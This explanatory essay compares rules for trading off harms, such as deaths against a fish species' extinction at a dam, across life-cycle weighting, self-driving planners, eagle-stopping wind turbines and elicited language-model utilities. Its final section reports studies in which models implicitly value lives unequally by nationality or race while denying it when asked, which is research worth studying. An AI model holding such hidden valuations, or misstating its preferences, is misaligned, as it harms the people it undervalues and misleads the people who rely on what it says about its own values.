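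Giving the rule more information is more useful. Rankings show that P causes fewer deaths than F, but not how many fewer. Sen proved in 1970 that knowing the sizes of the differences isn't enough unless a difference on one measure can be compared with a difference on another. With such comparisons, a weighted sum satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that the controller needs something like *k* to rank policies that harm both people and fish, not that it can't rank them.

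The theory also does not determine *k*. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the same conditions, and they think this makes comparisons such as "healthier" vague. They also reject the common argument that measures should get equal weight just as voters do, because fairness is owed to people, not to measures.

The problem looks worse when the measures are of different kinds. Deaths are a count, while an ecologist might grade the river only as poor, moderate or good. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about this case. If nobody can compare measures of one kind with measures of another, and the rule meets conditions like those of Weymark and Tsui, then one group of measures determines the result and the rest have no effect, even in a tie. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*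 contains related results for policies that affect several people in several ways, where a good rule depends on comparisons between people as well as between measures.

A builder could try to make the measures match, but reducing deaths to a ranking discards information, and turning "poor, moderate, good" into 1, 2 and 3 adds information the categories don't contain. Hedden and Nebel again answer by keeping track of units. They argue that the theorem treats real changes in the amounts like a switch from pounds to kilograms, which forces a rule to ignore them. Without that requirement, many rules are possible. For example, the dam's operator could decide that moving the river from poor to moderate is worth half an expected death, and moving it from moderate to good a tenth. No theorem forbids those numbers, though the operator has to choose them by judgment.

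### Judging each policy by its worst score

Another way to avoid choosing *k* is to rescale each measure so that the best policy on the list scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The controller then picks the policy whose worst score is lowest. The scores are:

| Policy | Deaths | Extinction risk | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |

M wins easily. The rule treats the full range of deaths on the list as equal to the full range of extinction risk, so it is less neutral than it looks. Two deaths count as much as one percentage point of extinction risk only because those are the gaps between P and F.

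Adding a useless policy can therefore change the result. If someone lists a policy with 21 expected deaths and a 2% extinction risk, which is plainly worse than F, the range of deaths grows from 2 to 20 and F's death score falls from 1 to 0.1. F now wins, with a worst score of 0.1 against 0.6 for M. Someone who preferred P could instead list a policy with one expected death and a 12% extinction risk. P's worst score would fall to 0.1, and P would win. A contractor could make any of the three policies win by choosing which bad options to include.

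Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this. *The benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* defines the ends of a global scale as the values that the decision-maker thinks deserve 0 and 10, whatever options are on the list. If the dam's operator set the ends at 0 and 10 deaths, and at 0% and 5% extinction risk, the worst scores would be 0.6 for P, 0.52 for M and 0.4 for F. Adding a policy could not change that order. But M would no longer win, and the operator would have to justify the ends of the scales, which is as hard as justifying *k*.

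Comparing policies only by their worst scores also violates Strong Pareto. On the original list, a policy with one death and a 2.6% risk would tie with M because both have a worst score of 0.6, even though the policy would save 0.9 more lives than M without increasing the risk to the fish. The builder can fix this by comparing the second-worst scores when the worst ones tie.

### Strict priority for human life

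Many people first suggest protecting human life before anything else. Under this rule, the controller minimises expected deaths, considers the fish only to break ties, and so chooses P.

Strict priority would also reject P in favor of a policy that caused 0.9999 expected deaths and was certain to wipe out the fish. For 20,000 residents, that switch would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 200 million. Few people would drive across town to reduce their own risk by that much. Strict priority satisfies Strong Pareto but not continuity. For many concepts, Hedden and Nebel find it extreme that the slightest loss on one measure should outweigh any gain on the others.

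Software makes this worse because forecasts of deaths are almost never exactly equal. In practice, the fish would have no influence, and even differences far smaller than the forecast's margin of error would determine the policy.

Ignoring small differences in deaths, an obvious repair, can make the ranking of policies circular. Suppose the controller treats two policies as equally safe if they differ by less than 1.5 deaths, then picks the one with the lower extinction risk. M beats P because they differ by 0.9 deaths and M is better for the fish. F beats M because they differ by 1.1 deaths and F is better still for the fish. But P beats F because they differ by 2 deaths and P causes fewer. Rounding deaths to the nearest whole number before comparing them prevents this, but 1.49 and 1.51 deaths then count as a whole death apart.

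Strict priority works better when the second measure is minor. An operator could reasonably use electricity revenue only to choose between schedules that are equally safe after rounding.

### Limits

An operator can also cap one harm and minimise the other. A cap of 2.6% on extinction risk allows M and F, and the operator chooses M because it causes fewer deaths. A cap of 3% leads to P, and a cap of 2% leads to F. With a suitable cap, this rule can select any Pareto-optimal policy, including ones such as M that a weighted sum never selects.

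Tiny changes matter too much close to the cap. Tightening it from 2.6% to 2.59% moves the controller from M to F and adds 1.1 deaths. The cap also ignores differences in extinction risk below it, so the controller would choose M over a policy with 1.901 deaths and a 0.1% extinction risk. During a severe drought, every policy might exceed the cap, so the software needs a second rule for that case.

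Caps make more sense for claims that people have as individuals. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a good result. Suppose each resident has a right not to face more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from the dam. If the risk is spread evenly over 20,000 people, each person's risk is 0.5 in 10,000 under P, 0.95 under M and 1.5 under F. F violates the right, and of the other two, M is better for the fish. But the families nearest the river face more danger than average, so the builder would have to calculate the risk for each household.

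In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that such limits may be hard to build into systems that learn by maximising a reward. Programmers have to specify every constraint fully in advance, and trained systems tend to respect constraints only approximately. This is less of a problem if the controller chooses from a short list of release policies, because ordinary code can remove any that break a limit before the optimiser runs.

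Gabriel also discusses satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods. A cap on its own works this way, since every policy below it counts as good enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a related design, the quantilizer, which ranks all options in a top tier of good outcomes equally. It might be safer than a strict optimiser if the objective contains a mistake, because it is less likely to pick an extreme option that exploits the mistake. But if P, M and F all fell in the top tier, it would choose among them at random.

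### Outranking

Outranking methods compare options in pairs, and a comparison can end with neither option beating the other. The best-known family is ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s. In ELECTRE's basic form, one option outranks another if the measures in its favour carry enough weight and it isn't vetoed for being far worse on any other measure.

Suppose deaths have 60% of the weight and extinction risk has 40%. An option outranks another if it is better on measures with at least 60% of the weight, but this is vetoed if its extinction risk is more than half a percentage point higher. P outranks M because it has fewer deaths and its extinction risk is only 0.4 points higher. Neither P nor M outranks F, because their extinction risks are 1 and 0.6 points higher than F's. F outranks neither of them, because it is better only on extinction risk, which has 40%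 of the weight. The shortlist is P and F, since no option outranks either.

The percentages here work like votes. P gets the full 60% whether it saves two lives or two thousand, so the weights don't show how many deaths are as bad as one extinction. Someone still has to choose the veto level, and with three or more measures the comparisons can form a cycle, as in majority voting, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

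An outranking method suits a committee that wants to cut forty options to five before discussing them. It also fits better than a weighted sum with the view that some options can't be compared. But the system controlling the dam has to choose one amount of water to release tonight, and an outranking method may leave it with two options.

### Choosing a rule

For the reservoir, a weighted sum with *k* in deaths per extinction is the best default. Its ranking doesn't depend on the unit or on which other policies are on the list, and critics can see the number they disagree with. If residents have a right to a minimum level of safety, the builder can first rule out policies that don't meet it, then use the weighted sum to choose among the rest.

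| Rule | Choice at the reservoir | What it needs | What it ignores | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | P or F, depending on the unit | Measures already in one unit | Differences between units | Adding deaths from several causes |
| Weighted sum | P if *k* is below 200, F if above | An exchange rate, and trade-offs that don't depend on other measures | Interactions between harms | Repeated choices after an accountable body has set *k* |
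| Weighted product | P or F, depending on the exponents | Exponents and positive numbers | The absolute size of a harm | Indices in which only percentage changes matter |
| Majority of measures | Three-way tie | A ranking on each measure | How large the differences are | Rough screening |
| Smallest worst score | M on the original list | Fixed, defensible ends for each scale | Every measure except the worst | Options that one very bad score would ruin |
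| Strict priority for life | P | Death estimates rounded to a sensible precision | The fish, except in ties | A second measure that is truly minor |
| Limits | P, M or F, depending on the cap | A cap, and a second rule for when nothing meets it | Differences below the cap | Rights, legal duties and known danger points |
| Outranking | Shortlist of P and F | Voting weights and veto levels | The size of differences too small for a veto | Narrowing a long list for discussion |

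## Exchange rates in existing decision systems

A builder who chooses a weighted sum for the reservoir controller still needs a value for *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction. The builder could borrow it from a system already in use. Some developers publish their exchange rates as prices. In other systems, the rate follows from settings that engineers chose for other reasons, so an auditor has to work it out.

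The clearest published examples come from life-cycle assessment, a method for adding up the environmental damage a product causes, from mining its raw materials to disposing of it. Companies use it, for instance, to choose between two kinds of packaging. Some versions put a price on both a lost year of healthy life and a lost species.

### From emissions to a single score

The analyst first lists how many kilograms of each substance the product releases and how much of each resource it uses. Models then estimate the damage. EPS, a Swedish system described in *EPS weighting factors* (Steen and Rydberg, 2020), typically follows each emission along 10 to 20 pathways, such as from smoke to heart disease. The last step, weighting, converts the different kinds of damage into one unit.

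Suppose a factory emits 1,000 kg of a pollutant, and each kilogram destroys 0.0001 years of healthy life and adds one trillionth to the expected number of extinctions. The damage is 0.1 years of healthy life and one billionth of a species. The Japanese system LIME3 prices a healthy year at $10,000 and a species at $6.6 billion, so the harm to health costs $1,000 and the harm to species costs $6.60.

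The main international standard, ISO 14044, treats weighting, the last step, differently from the others. It says that weighting steps are "based on value-choices and are not scientifically based" (text reproduced in BBSQ's *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025), a draft standard for the Bahamas). ISO (2006) bans weighting in studies that support public claims that one product is better than a competitor or equivalent to it. Reports of weighted results to outside parties must also give the results from before weighting. NIST, the US standards institute, offers several sets of weights in its BEES software and repeats the ban to users. ISO's 2022 guidance covers single scores in more detail but recommends no particular weights.

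A shampoo maker therefore can't use a weighted score to advertise its product as greener than a rival's, but it can use the score privately to decide which shampoo to make. The ban doesn't apply to a dam controller either, but the controller's builder can still follow the reporting rule by logging expected deaths and extinction risk separately from the weighted total.

Researchers at the European Commission were equally doubtful that science could supply the weights. In *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint*, Sala, Cerutti and Pant (2018) wrote that no consensus on weighting seemed achievable, and looked for a workable convention instead. They combined evidence with the judgments of experts and the public to weight 16 kinds of impact, then multiplied each weight by a factor for how robust the underlying estimates were. Chemicals that cause cancer started with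 6.8% of the total weight but ended with 2.1%, because their robustness factor was only 0.17, compared with 0.87 for climate change. An alternative set of weights leaves out toxic chemicals.

Giving uncertain estimates low weights confuses how bad a harm is with how well anyone can measure it. A cancer death is just as bad when toxicologists are unsure how many such deaths a chemical causes. Low weights may make a product label more stable, but a controller that used them would shift harm towards the types of harm that scientists understand least.

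### How LIME3 prices a species

LIME3's prices come from a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose among packages of changes. Murakami, Itsubo and colleagues (2017), in *Development of weighting factors for G20 countries. Part 2*, asked each respondent eight questions. Each question offered two policies and the option of no change. The policies differed in how much health each person would lose, how many species and how much forest the world would lose, how much of the world's natural resources would be used up, and how much extra tax each household would pay per year. Rows of black dots showed the size of each loss. The pooled results cover 6,183 respondents in the G20 countries.

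A statistical model then estimates how strongly each feature affects people's choices. Let *β*(species), *β*(day) and *β*(tax) be the effects of losing one more species, of each person losing one more day of healthy life, and of paying one more dollar. Dividing by the effect of the tax gives a household's willingness to pay (WTP), and the two prices follow:

Value of a species = [*β*(species) ÷ *β*(tax)] × *F*

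Value of a healthy year = [*β*(day) ÷ *β*(tax)] × (*F* ÷ *D*) × 365

Here *F* is the number of households in the world, about 1.79 billion, and *D* is the number of people, about 7.05 billion. At the pooled price of $6.6 billion per species, an average household would pay about $3.70 to save one species. It would pay about $108 to spare everyone a day's loss of health. A household has nearly four people, so this is about $27 per person for each day, or $10,000 for each year.

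US respondents gave lower values, $2,900 for a healthy year and $1.7 billion for a species. The species figure is about 95 cents per household multiplied by every household in the world. At that rate, the 130 million US households would together pay roughly $120 million.

### Borrowing a number for the reservoir

To get *k* from LIME3, the builder needs the number of healthy years lost per death. If that number is 40, a death is valued at $400,000 at the pooled price, and one species equals $6.6 billion ÷ $400,000 = 16,500 deaths. A builder might well find $400,000 far too low and use an official value of a statistical life (VSL) instead. The third and fourth rows below use a rounded VSL of $13 million, which lies between the two US agencies' figures.

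| Value of a death | Value of the fish species | *k* | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME3, all respondents: $400,000 | LIME3, all respondents: $6.6 billion | 16,500 | F |
| LIME3, US respondents: $116,000 | LIME3, US respondents: $1.7 billion | 14,700 | F |
| VSL: $13 million | LIME3, all respondents: $6.6 billion | 508 | F |
| VSL: $13 million | LIME3, US respondents: $1.7 billion | 131 | P |

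Policies P and F tie at *k* = 200, so the choice of source determines which one the controller follows. An American builder could easily choose the last row, since it pairs a US species value with a US VSL and seems the most consistent for a US dam.

It is actually one of the least consistent, because the two numbers come from different kinds of evidence. When both prices come from LIME3, the effect of the tax and the number of households cancel out:

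*k* = [*β*(species) ÷ *β*(day)] × *D* ÷ (365 × 40)

In the pooled data, losing one species mattered about 3.4% as much as everyone in the world losing a day of healthy life. A day each for 7.05 billion people equals the years lost in about 483,000 deaths, so losing one species mattered about as much as 16,500 deaths. This ratio stays the same if all the survey's prices are too high or too low by the same proportion, for example because people promised more tax than they would really pay.

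If the builder substitutes a VSL only for the price of deaths, nothing cancels. Spread over 40 years, a VSL of $13 million is $325,000 per year of life, 32.5 times LIME3's pooled price, so *k* falls by the same factor. Most US estimates of the VSL reflect the extra pay workers get for risks to themselves, whereas LIME3 asked about a small change in average health around the world. Murakami and colleagues note that people usually pay less to reduce risks that are public, delayed and environmental. LIME3's species price is also lower than those in earlier studies, which asked about particular animals and plants nearby, so replacing only the low price for deaths tilts the comparison towards people.

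Taking both numbers from LIME3 gives a more consistent answer. The G8 countries' values imply a *k* of about 21,600 and Argentina's about 5,700, and both favour F. This answer could still be wrong because of how the questionnaire presented the losses. It set a current loss of four days of health per person each year beside a loss of 100 species. Across the world, those four days equal the years lost in 1.9 million deaths. Respondents who didn't realise this would have given health too little weight, making *k* too high.

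LIME2, an earlier version of the system, gives more reason for doubt. It asked Japanese households about losing one species a year, closer to home. LIME3 asked about losing 100 species a year worldwide, and the Japanese value per species fell from $240 billion to $4.1 billion. The total value therefore rose only from $240 billion to $410 billion for a loss 100 times as large. Murakami and colleagues explain the fall by people's greater concern for nature near them. That is probably part of it, but people who wanted to "save some species" and paid little attention to how many would have answered in much the same way. The 16,500 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so rejecting the table's last row isn't enough reason for a builder to adopt the first.

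### A price that is not per species

In EPS, Steen and Rydberg value a lost year of life at €97,300, nearly ten times LIME3's pooled figure, and biodiversity at €69.2 billion. At 40 lost years per death, the biodiversity value equals that of about 17,800 deaths, which appears to strongly support LIME3's 16,500.

The match is a coincidence, because €69.2 billion is the price of the entire threat to all red-listed species, not of one species. The indicator is the "share of threat to redlisted species", so an activity that causes a billionth of the threat costs €69. Dividing the price evenly among the more than 48,000 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as threatened gives about €1.4 million per species. At that price, *k* would be about 0.4, and the controller would follow P.

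That figure isn't a good estimate of a species' worth either. EPS bases its biodiversity price on the cost of preservation, which can be far below what people would lose if preservation failed.

Some of the system's other numbers would be dangerous in an optimiser. Steen and Rydberg value a kilogram of ammonia released into the air at −€43.40 and a kilogram of sulphur oxides at −€8.45, so these emissions reduce the calculated total damage. This is probably because the models include useful side effects, such as cooling the climate or fertilising plants. Software that minimised the EPS total would favour releasing more ammonia, whereas a product designer could ignore that result.

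### Weights without money

The GLAM project, backed by the United Nations Environment Programme, left money out of its weighting. *Weighting factors for LCA* (Subaşı, Askham and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 3,198 people in countries at every income level. Respondents chose among scenarios with different losses of human health, ecosystem quality, and natural resources and ecosystem services. The weights were 0.42 for health, 0.31 for ecosystems and 0.26 for resources. People in high-income countries gave ecosystems 0.41 and health 0.34, while people in low-income countries gave ecosystems 0.24 and health 0.54.

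These weights apply to fixed amounts of harm, which the project calls normalisation values, so the 0.42 for health and 0.31 for ecosystems don't compare one death with one extinction. For health, the amount is 37 days of healthy life per person per year, the average of two versions of the survey. For ecosystems, it is a state in which 12% of land species are at risk of extinction.

As a rough conversion, 37 days for each person in the world adds up to the years lost in about 19 million deaths, so the ecosystem loss counts as much as 14 million deaths. If the plants and animals covered include roughly 400,000 species, 12% is 48,000, and *k* is about 300. Weights from high-income countries give a *k* of about 490, which favours F, while those from low-income countries give about 180, which favours P. None of these values is suitable for operating a dam, because the conversion treats species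 at risk as already extinct and compares one year's loss of health with a lasting danger to wildlife. Still, the difference between rich and poor respondents is large enough to change the controller's choice.

The project's methods for calculating the weights add further doubt. One method applies an exponential function to the strength of each preference, then scales the results to add up to one. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore produce weights in a ratio of 1.8 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The other method finds weights that fit each person's answers. If several sets fit equally well, it selects the one whose smallest weight is largest, which favours equal weights. The two methods gave almost identical averages, but neither directly measures how people trade one harm for another, so their agreement is weaker support for the weights than it seems.

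Normalisation can also matter more than the weights. In the project's worked example, a kilogram of tinned yellowfin tuna, ecosystem damage makes up over 95% of the score. The weights from low-income countries raise health's weight relative to ecosystems by about two-thirds, but using them would still leave ecosystem damage at over 90% of the score.

In 2025, members of the same project published a review of 27 weighting methods and found none that fully met all 16 of their criteria. The review separates trade-off rates, which give the number of units of one harm that equal a unit of another, from importance coefficients, such as 80 points for health and 20 for nature. Only a trade-off rate can serve as *k*. All eight monetary methods produce one, but none of the four methods that measure distance from a policy target does. Some methods take the weights from the data instead of asking people.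 The entropy method, for example, gives more weight to a measure when the options differ more on it. At the reservoir, adding an unusually deadly policy to the list would by itself increase the weight on deaths.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car's planner, which picks the path with the lowest weighted total, also needs exchange rates, but its makers don't usually describe them as prices. Suppose the planner adds one point for each second of delay and 500,000 points for each expected serious injury. It will then accept up to a 1-in-500,000 chance of seriously injuring someone to save one second. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, these weights imply a price of about $2,800 per serious injury.

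The same weight on risk can have different effects depending on whose risk it covers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines three versions of the risk term. The egoistic version counts only the risk other road users pose to the car, the altruistic version counts only the risk the car poses to them, and the collective version counts both at half weight. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) likewise compares a "selfish" mode with an "ethical" one that includes everyone on the road.

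The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), makes more of these choices explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. From the rest, it chooses the path with the lowest sum of risk, discomfort and lost time. If no acceptable path exists, it minimises risk alone.

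The risk term is itself a weighted sum. One part is the average risk to everyone present, a second penalises unequal risks, and a third penalises the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who steps out illegally.

Averaging risk across people can let the car put one person in more danger when others are nearby. If a cyclist is the only person near the car, the average risk equals the cyclist's risk. If nine other people stand safely on the pavement, the average falls to a tenth of that, although the cyclist is in just as much danger. The terms for time and comfort stay the same, so the average-risk term lets the car take about ten times as much risk with the cyclist to save the same second. The penalty for unequal risks also shrinks in a crowd. The maximum acceptable risk and the penalty for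 the worst harm limit the damage, but only if they are set strictly enough.

The term for responsibility has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the car never to seek to endanger a responsible person for no benefit. But their printed formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the reduction for responsibility. With ten road users, a pedestrian who is 20% responsible adds a tenth of their risk to the average, while the reduction subtracts a fifth of it. Together, these two parts would reward the car for endangering the pedestrian more. This may be only a misprint, but an audit of exchange rates should look for errors like it.

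Animals enter these systems mainly through a German rule. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission the transport minister appointed, contains 20 rules for automated cars. One rule, quoted in the law firm Foley's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars*, is that cars "must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents personal injury. This gives people strict priority, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Braking for a deer slightly raises the risk that the car behind will crash into the car and injure its passengers, so on a literal reading the car should seldom brake for one.

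Ranking animals below people also differs from leaving them out of the calculation. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude property damage because personal injury must take priority, and their harm scale covers only people. If a dog runs into an empty street, a car that follows the German rule can brake, since nobody is at risk. A planner with no term for animals gives the dog's life no weight, so the discomfort of braking outweighs it and the car drives on unless hitting the dog would endanger a person.

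### Wind turbines that stop for eagles

Some wind farms use cameras and software to spot approaching eagles and stop the turbines before the birds reach them. With each stop, the wind farm gives up electricity to reduce the chance of a death, so the system has an exchange rate between eagles and money.

In 2021, Christopher McClure and colleagues reported a trial of such a system at a wind farm in Wyoming. They compared eagle deaths there before and after installation with deaths at a second wind farm without the system. Deaths fell by 63% at the first site and more than doubled at the second. They estimated that the system had reduced deaths by 82%, assuming that the first site would otherwise have followed the trend at the second. Manuela Huso and Daniel Dalthorp later reanalysed the trial and found little evidence that the system had reduced the death rate.

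The dispute matters for the price of an eagle, which is the system's total cost divided by the number of deaths it prevents. Suppose a wind farm would kill ten eagles a year without the system, and that it spends $350,000 a year on equipment and staff and loses $150,000 worth of electricity. The total is $500,000 a year:

| Reduction in eagle deaths | Deaths avoided per year | Cost per eagle saved |
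|---|---|---|
| 82% | 8.2 | $61,000 |
| 63% | 6.3 | $79,000 |
| 10% | 1 | $500,000 |
| None | 0 | No finite price |

The operator pays the same amount in every row, so the differences between rows don't show how much it values eagles. If it bought the system expecting an 82% reduction, it was willing to pay at least $61,000 per eagle. It may have been paying mostly to avoid legal action, since US law forbids killing eagles without a permit.

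The stops can also cause human deaths. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the lost electricity comes to 3,000 megawatt-hours a year. If coal plants replace it and their pollution kills 25 people per million megawatt-hours, the stops would cause 0.075 expected deaths a year. If they save 8.2 eagles, that is one human death for about every 110 eagles. The people running the wind farm have probably not considered this rate. Replacing the lost electricity with gas or stored solar power would cause far fewer deaths.

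To see how the software treats a particular bird, an auditor should divide the cost of one more stop by the chance that it saves an eagle, rather than use an average over the year. If a stop loses $5 worth of electricity and has a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving an eagle, the implied price is $100,000 per eagle. This calculation excludes the cost of the equipment because the operator has already paid it.

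If the software always stops a turbine when an eagle comes within a fixed distance, the implied price per eagle changes with the weather and the market. In light wind the stop might cost $1, which implies $20,000 per eagle. During a power shortage it might cost $50, which implies $1 million. An operator who wanted a constant price of $100,000 would have to vary the distance, stopping the turbine earlier when electricity is cheap and later when it is expensive. For the same total loss of electricity, that rule would save more eagles if the software estimated collision risk accurately.

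## Exchange rates in language models

Researchers can work out an exchange rate between harms from the choices made by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, even though nobody writes one into it. Builders have a practical reason to do this. MARLIN, the reservoir controller from the first section, lets a language model adjust the controller's reward, so the model's weighting of floods against fish could affect a dam's gates without anyone having chosen that weighting.

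### From choices to a rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed the best-known method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed a model two short descriptions of the world, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and asked which it preferred. It could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

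They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means each win half the time. If the gap between the means equals the square root in the formula, the better outcome wins 84% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best match the model's choices.

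The last step turns utilities into quantities. For each good, such as lives saved in Japan, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the quantity. The exchange rate comes from finding the quantities of two goods that have the same utility.

Suppose a model's utility is 0.5 ln(*N*) + 1 for saving *N* human lives and 0.4 ln(*N*) + 3.5 for saving *N* fish species. Saving one species then has a utility of 3.5, the same as saving 148 lives, so *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction, is 148. Saving ten species has the same utility as saving 936 lives, or about 94 lives per species, so the exchange rate depends on how many species are saved.

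A logarithmic curve is also hard to reconcile with the reservoir calculation, which treats every expected death as equally bad. On the curve for lives, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds the same utility as saving two people instead of one.

Small errors in the utilities can become large errors in the rate, because the last step takes an exponential. If one species had a utility of 3.65 instead of 3.5, *k* would be 200, the point where policies P and F tie. With variances of 1, the model would then choose the species over 148 lives about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

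### Lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues applied the first part of the method to 23 models and 500 outcomes. More capable models made choices that fitted a single ranking better. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% for the largest models.

The exchange rates alarmed many readers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives. Its choices also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

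A later replication used newer models and compared people by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that a white person's life was worth an eighteenth of a South Asian person's. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for most racial groups, but white lives were worth about a twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast's valuations were close to equal across race and sex. Large gaps therefore occur in models other than GPT-4o, but they are not inevitable.

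The replication also gave a reason to doubt that the rates measure the value of lives. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from last. The two phrases refer to mostly the same people, so much of the difference must come from the wording.

### How the question changes the answer

The original question did not make clear what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. A critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with options stating that saving one group meant the other group died. The exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The remaining differences may have been partly noise.

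The critic suggested that models treated the options as pieces of news. News that doctors saved someone from malaria in Nigeria is good, but the same news from the United States is more worrying, because malaria is rare there and the case might signal an outbreak. A model could prefer the Nigerian news without placing less value on an American life. Mazeika and colleagues asked which "state of the world" the model would prefer, so this is a reasonable reading of their question, and it makes the word "exchange" misleading.

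Letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, according to the study's lead author. A model that makes decisions about people's lives will probably reason first, so one-letter answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour. But a builder might turn reasoning off to save time or money, and then the one-letter answers would be relevant.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. One had four points and forced the model to lean towards a country, while the other had a fifth, neutral point in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

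Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result does not show that the rate is one American life rather than ten. A neutral answer could mean either that the model treats the lives as equal or that it avoids comparing people by nationality. Varying the number of lives on each side would help to distinguish these. A model that treats lives equally should prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese person, while a model that avoids the comparison would stay neutral.

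The task a model is doing when it answers a question can matter as much as the question's wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes from a set of 50, which included preventing deaths, receiving money and saving animals. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of preferences hardly changed across tasks, and models almost always preferred saving a life to receiving money and receiving money to owing it.

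The exchange rates changed much more. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The median difference was a factor of 2.47 overall and 1.89 for human lives against money.

If every death counts equally, *k* is this kind of ratio, the utility of an extinction divided by the utility of a death. A model with a *k* of 130 in one context might therefore have a *k* of 321 in another, and would switch from P to F. Context can also reverse rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it had no task or was writing news or a Reddit post.

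Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what a user wanted. Either way, an exchange rate measured by asking a model a question without context doesn't show which rate the model will follow in the dam's software.

### A referendum on clean water

Economists have long had to judge survey answers without knowing the true value. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied economists' tests for such answers to six language models, using a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The model could reason first but had to end with yes or no.

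The tests are stronger when the model acts as an adviser, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger clean-up than for a smaller one has made a mistake, while a person who would pay less may be tired or confused.

The most basic test is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed it, voting yes in all 600 trials about particular watersheds for a household with a $75,000 income. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time even when the tax was $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was distant, but voted to clean up the household's own watershed at almost any tax level. The two newest models passed the test, with support falling to zero at $3,000 for Claude Sonnet 5 and to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

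Scope tests, which economists devised for human surveys, gave mixed results. When one clean-up included everything in another and more, the six models produced only one violation, which chance could explain. But when Alexander and Kling compared the local watershed with the whole region containing it, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored.

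Willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of the 69 scored comparisons, but many values were above the $3,000 limit, where a comparison could pass by default. A model that answers yes to every question can also pass scope and income tests without weighing anything.

Sonnet 5 and Terra were coherent, but their values were far from people's. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. A 1% rise in income raised the models' values by 1.0% to 2.2%, while in human surveys the increase is usually well below 1%. Alexander and Kling suggest that a model could pass the tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance.

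An error of that size would change the decision at the reservoir. Suppose US households would pay an average of $5 to save the fish. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.7 million, *k* is about 61 and the controller should follow P. A model that overstates the amount fourfold would put it at $20, raising *k* to 243 and switching the controller to F. As with LIME3's prices, the errors would cancel only if the builder also took the VSL from the model and the model overstated both values by the same factor.

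The human means can't be treated as the correct values either, since people's survey answers have the problems described earlier. The models' answers were no more stable than people's. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000 every time. Letting Haiku reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

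### Predicting people's choices

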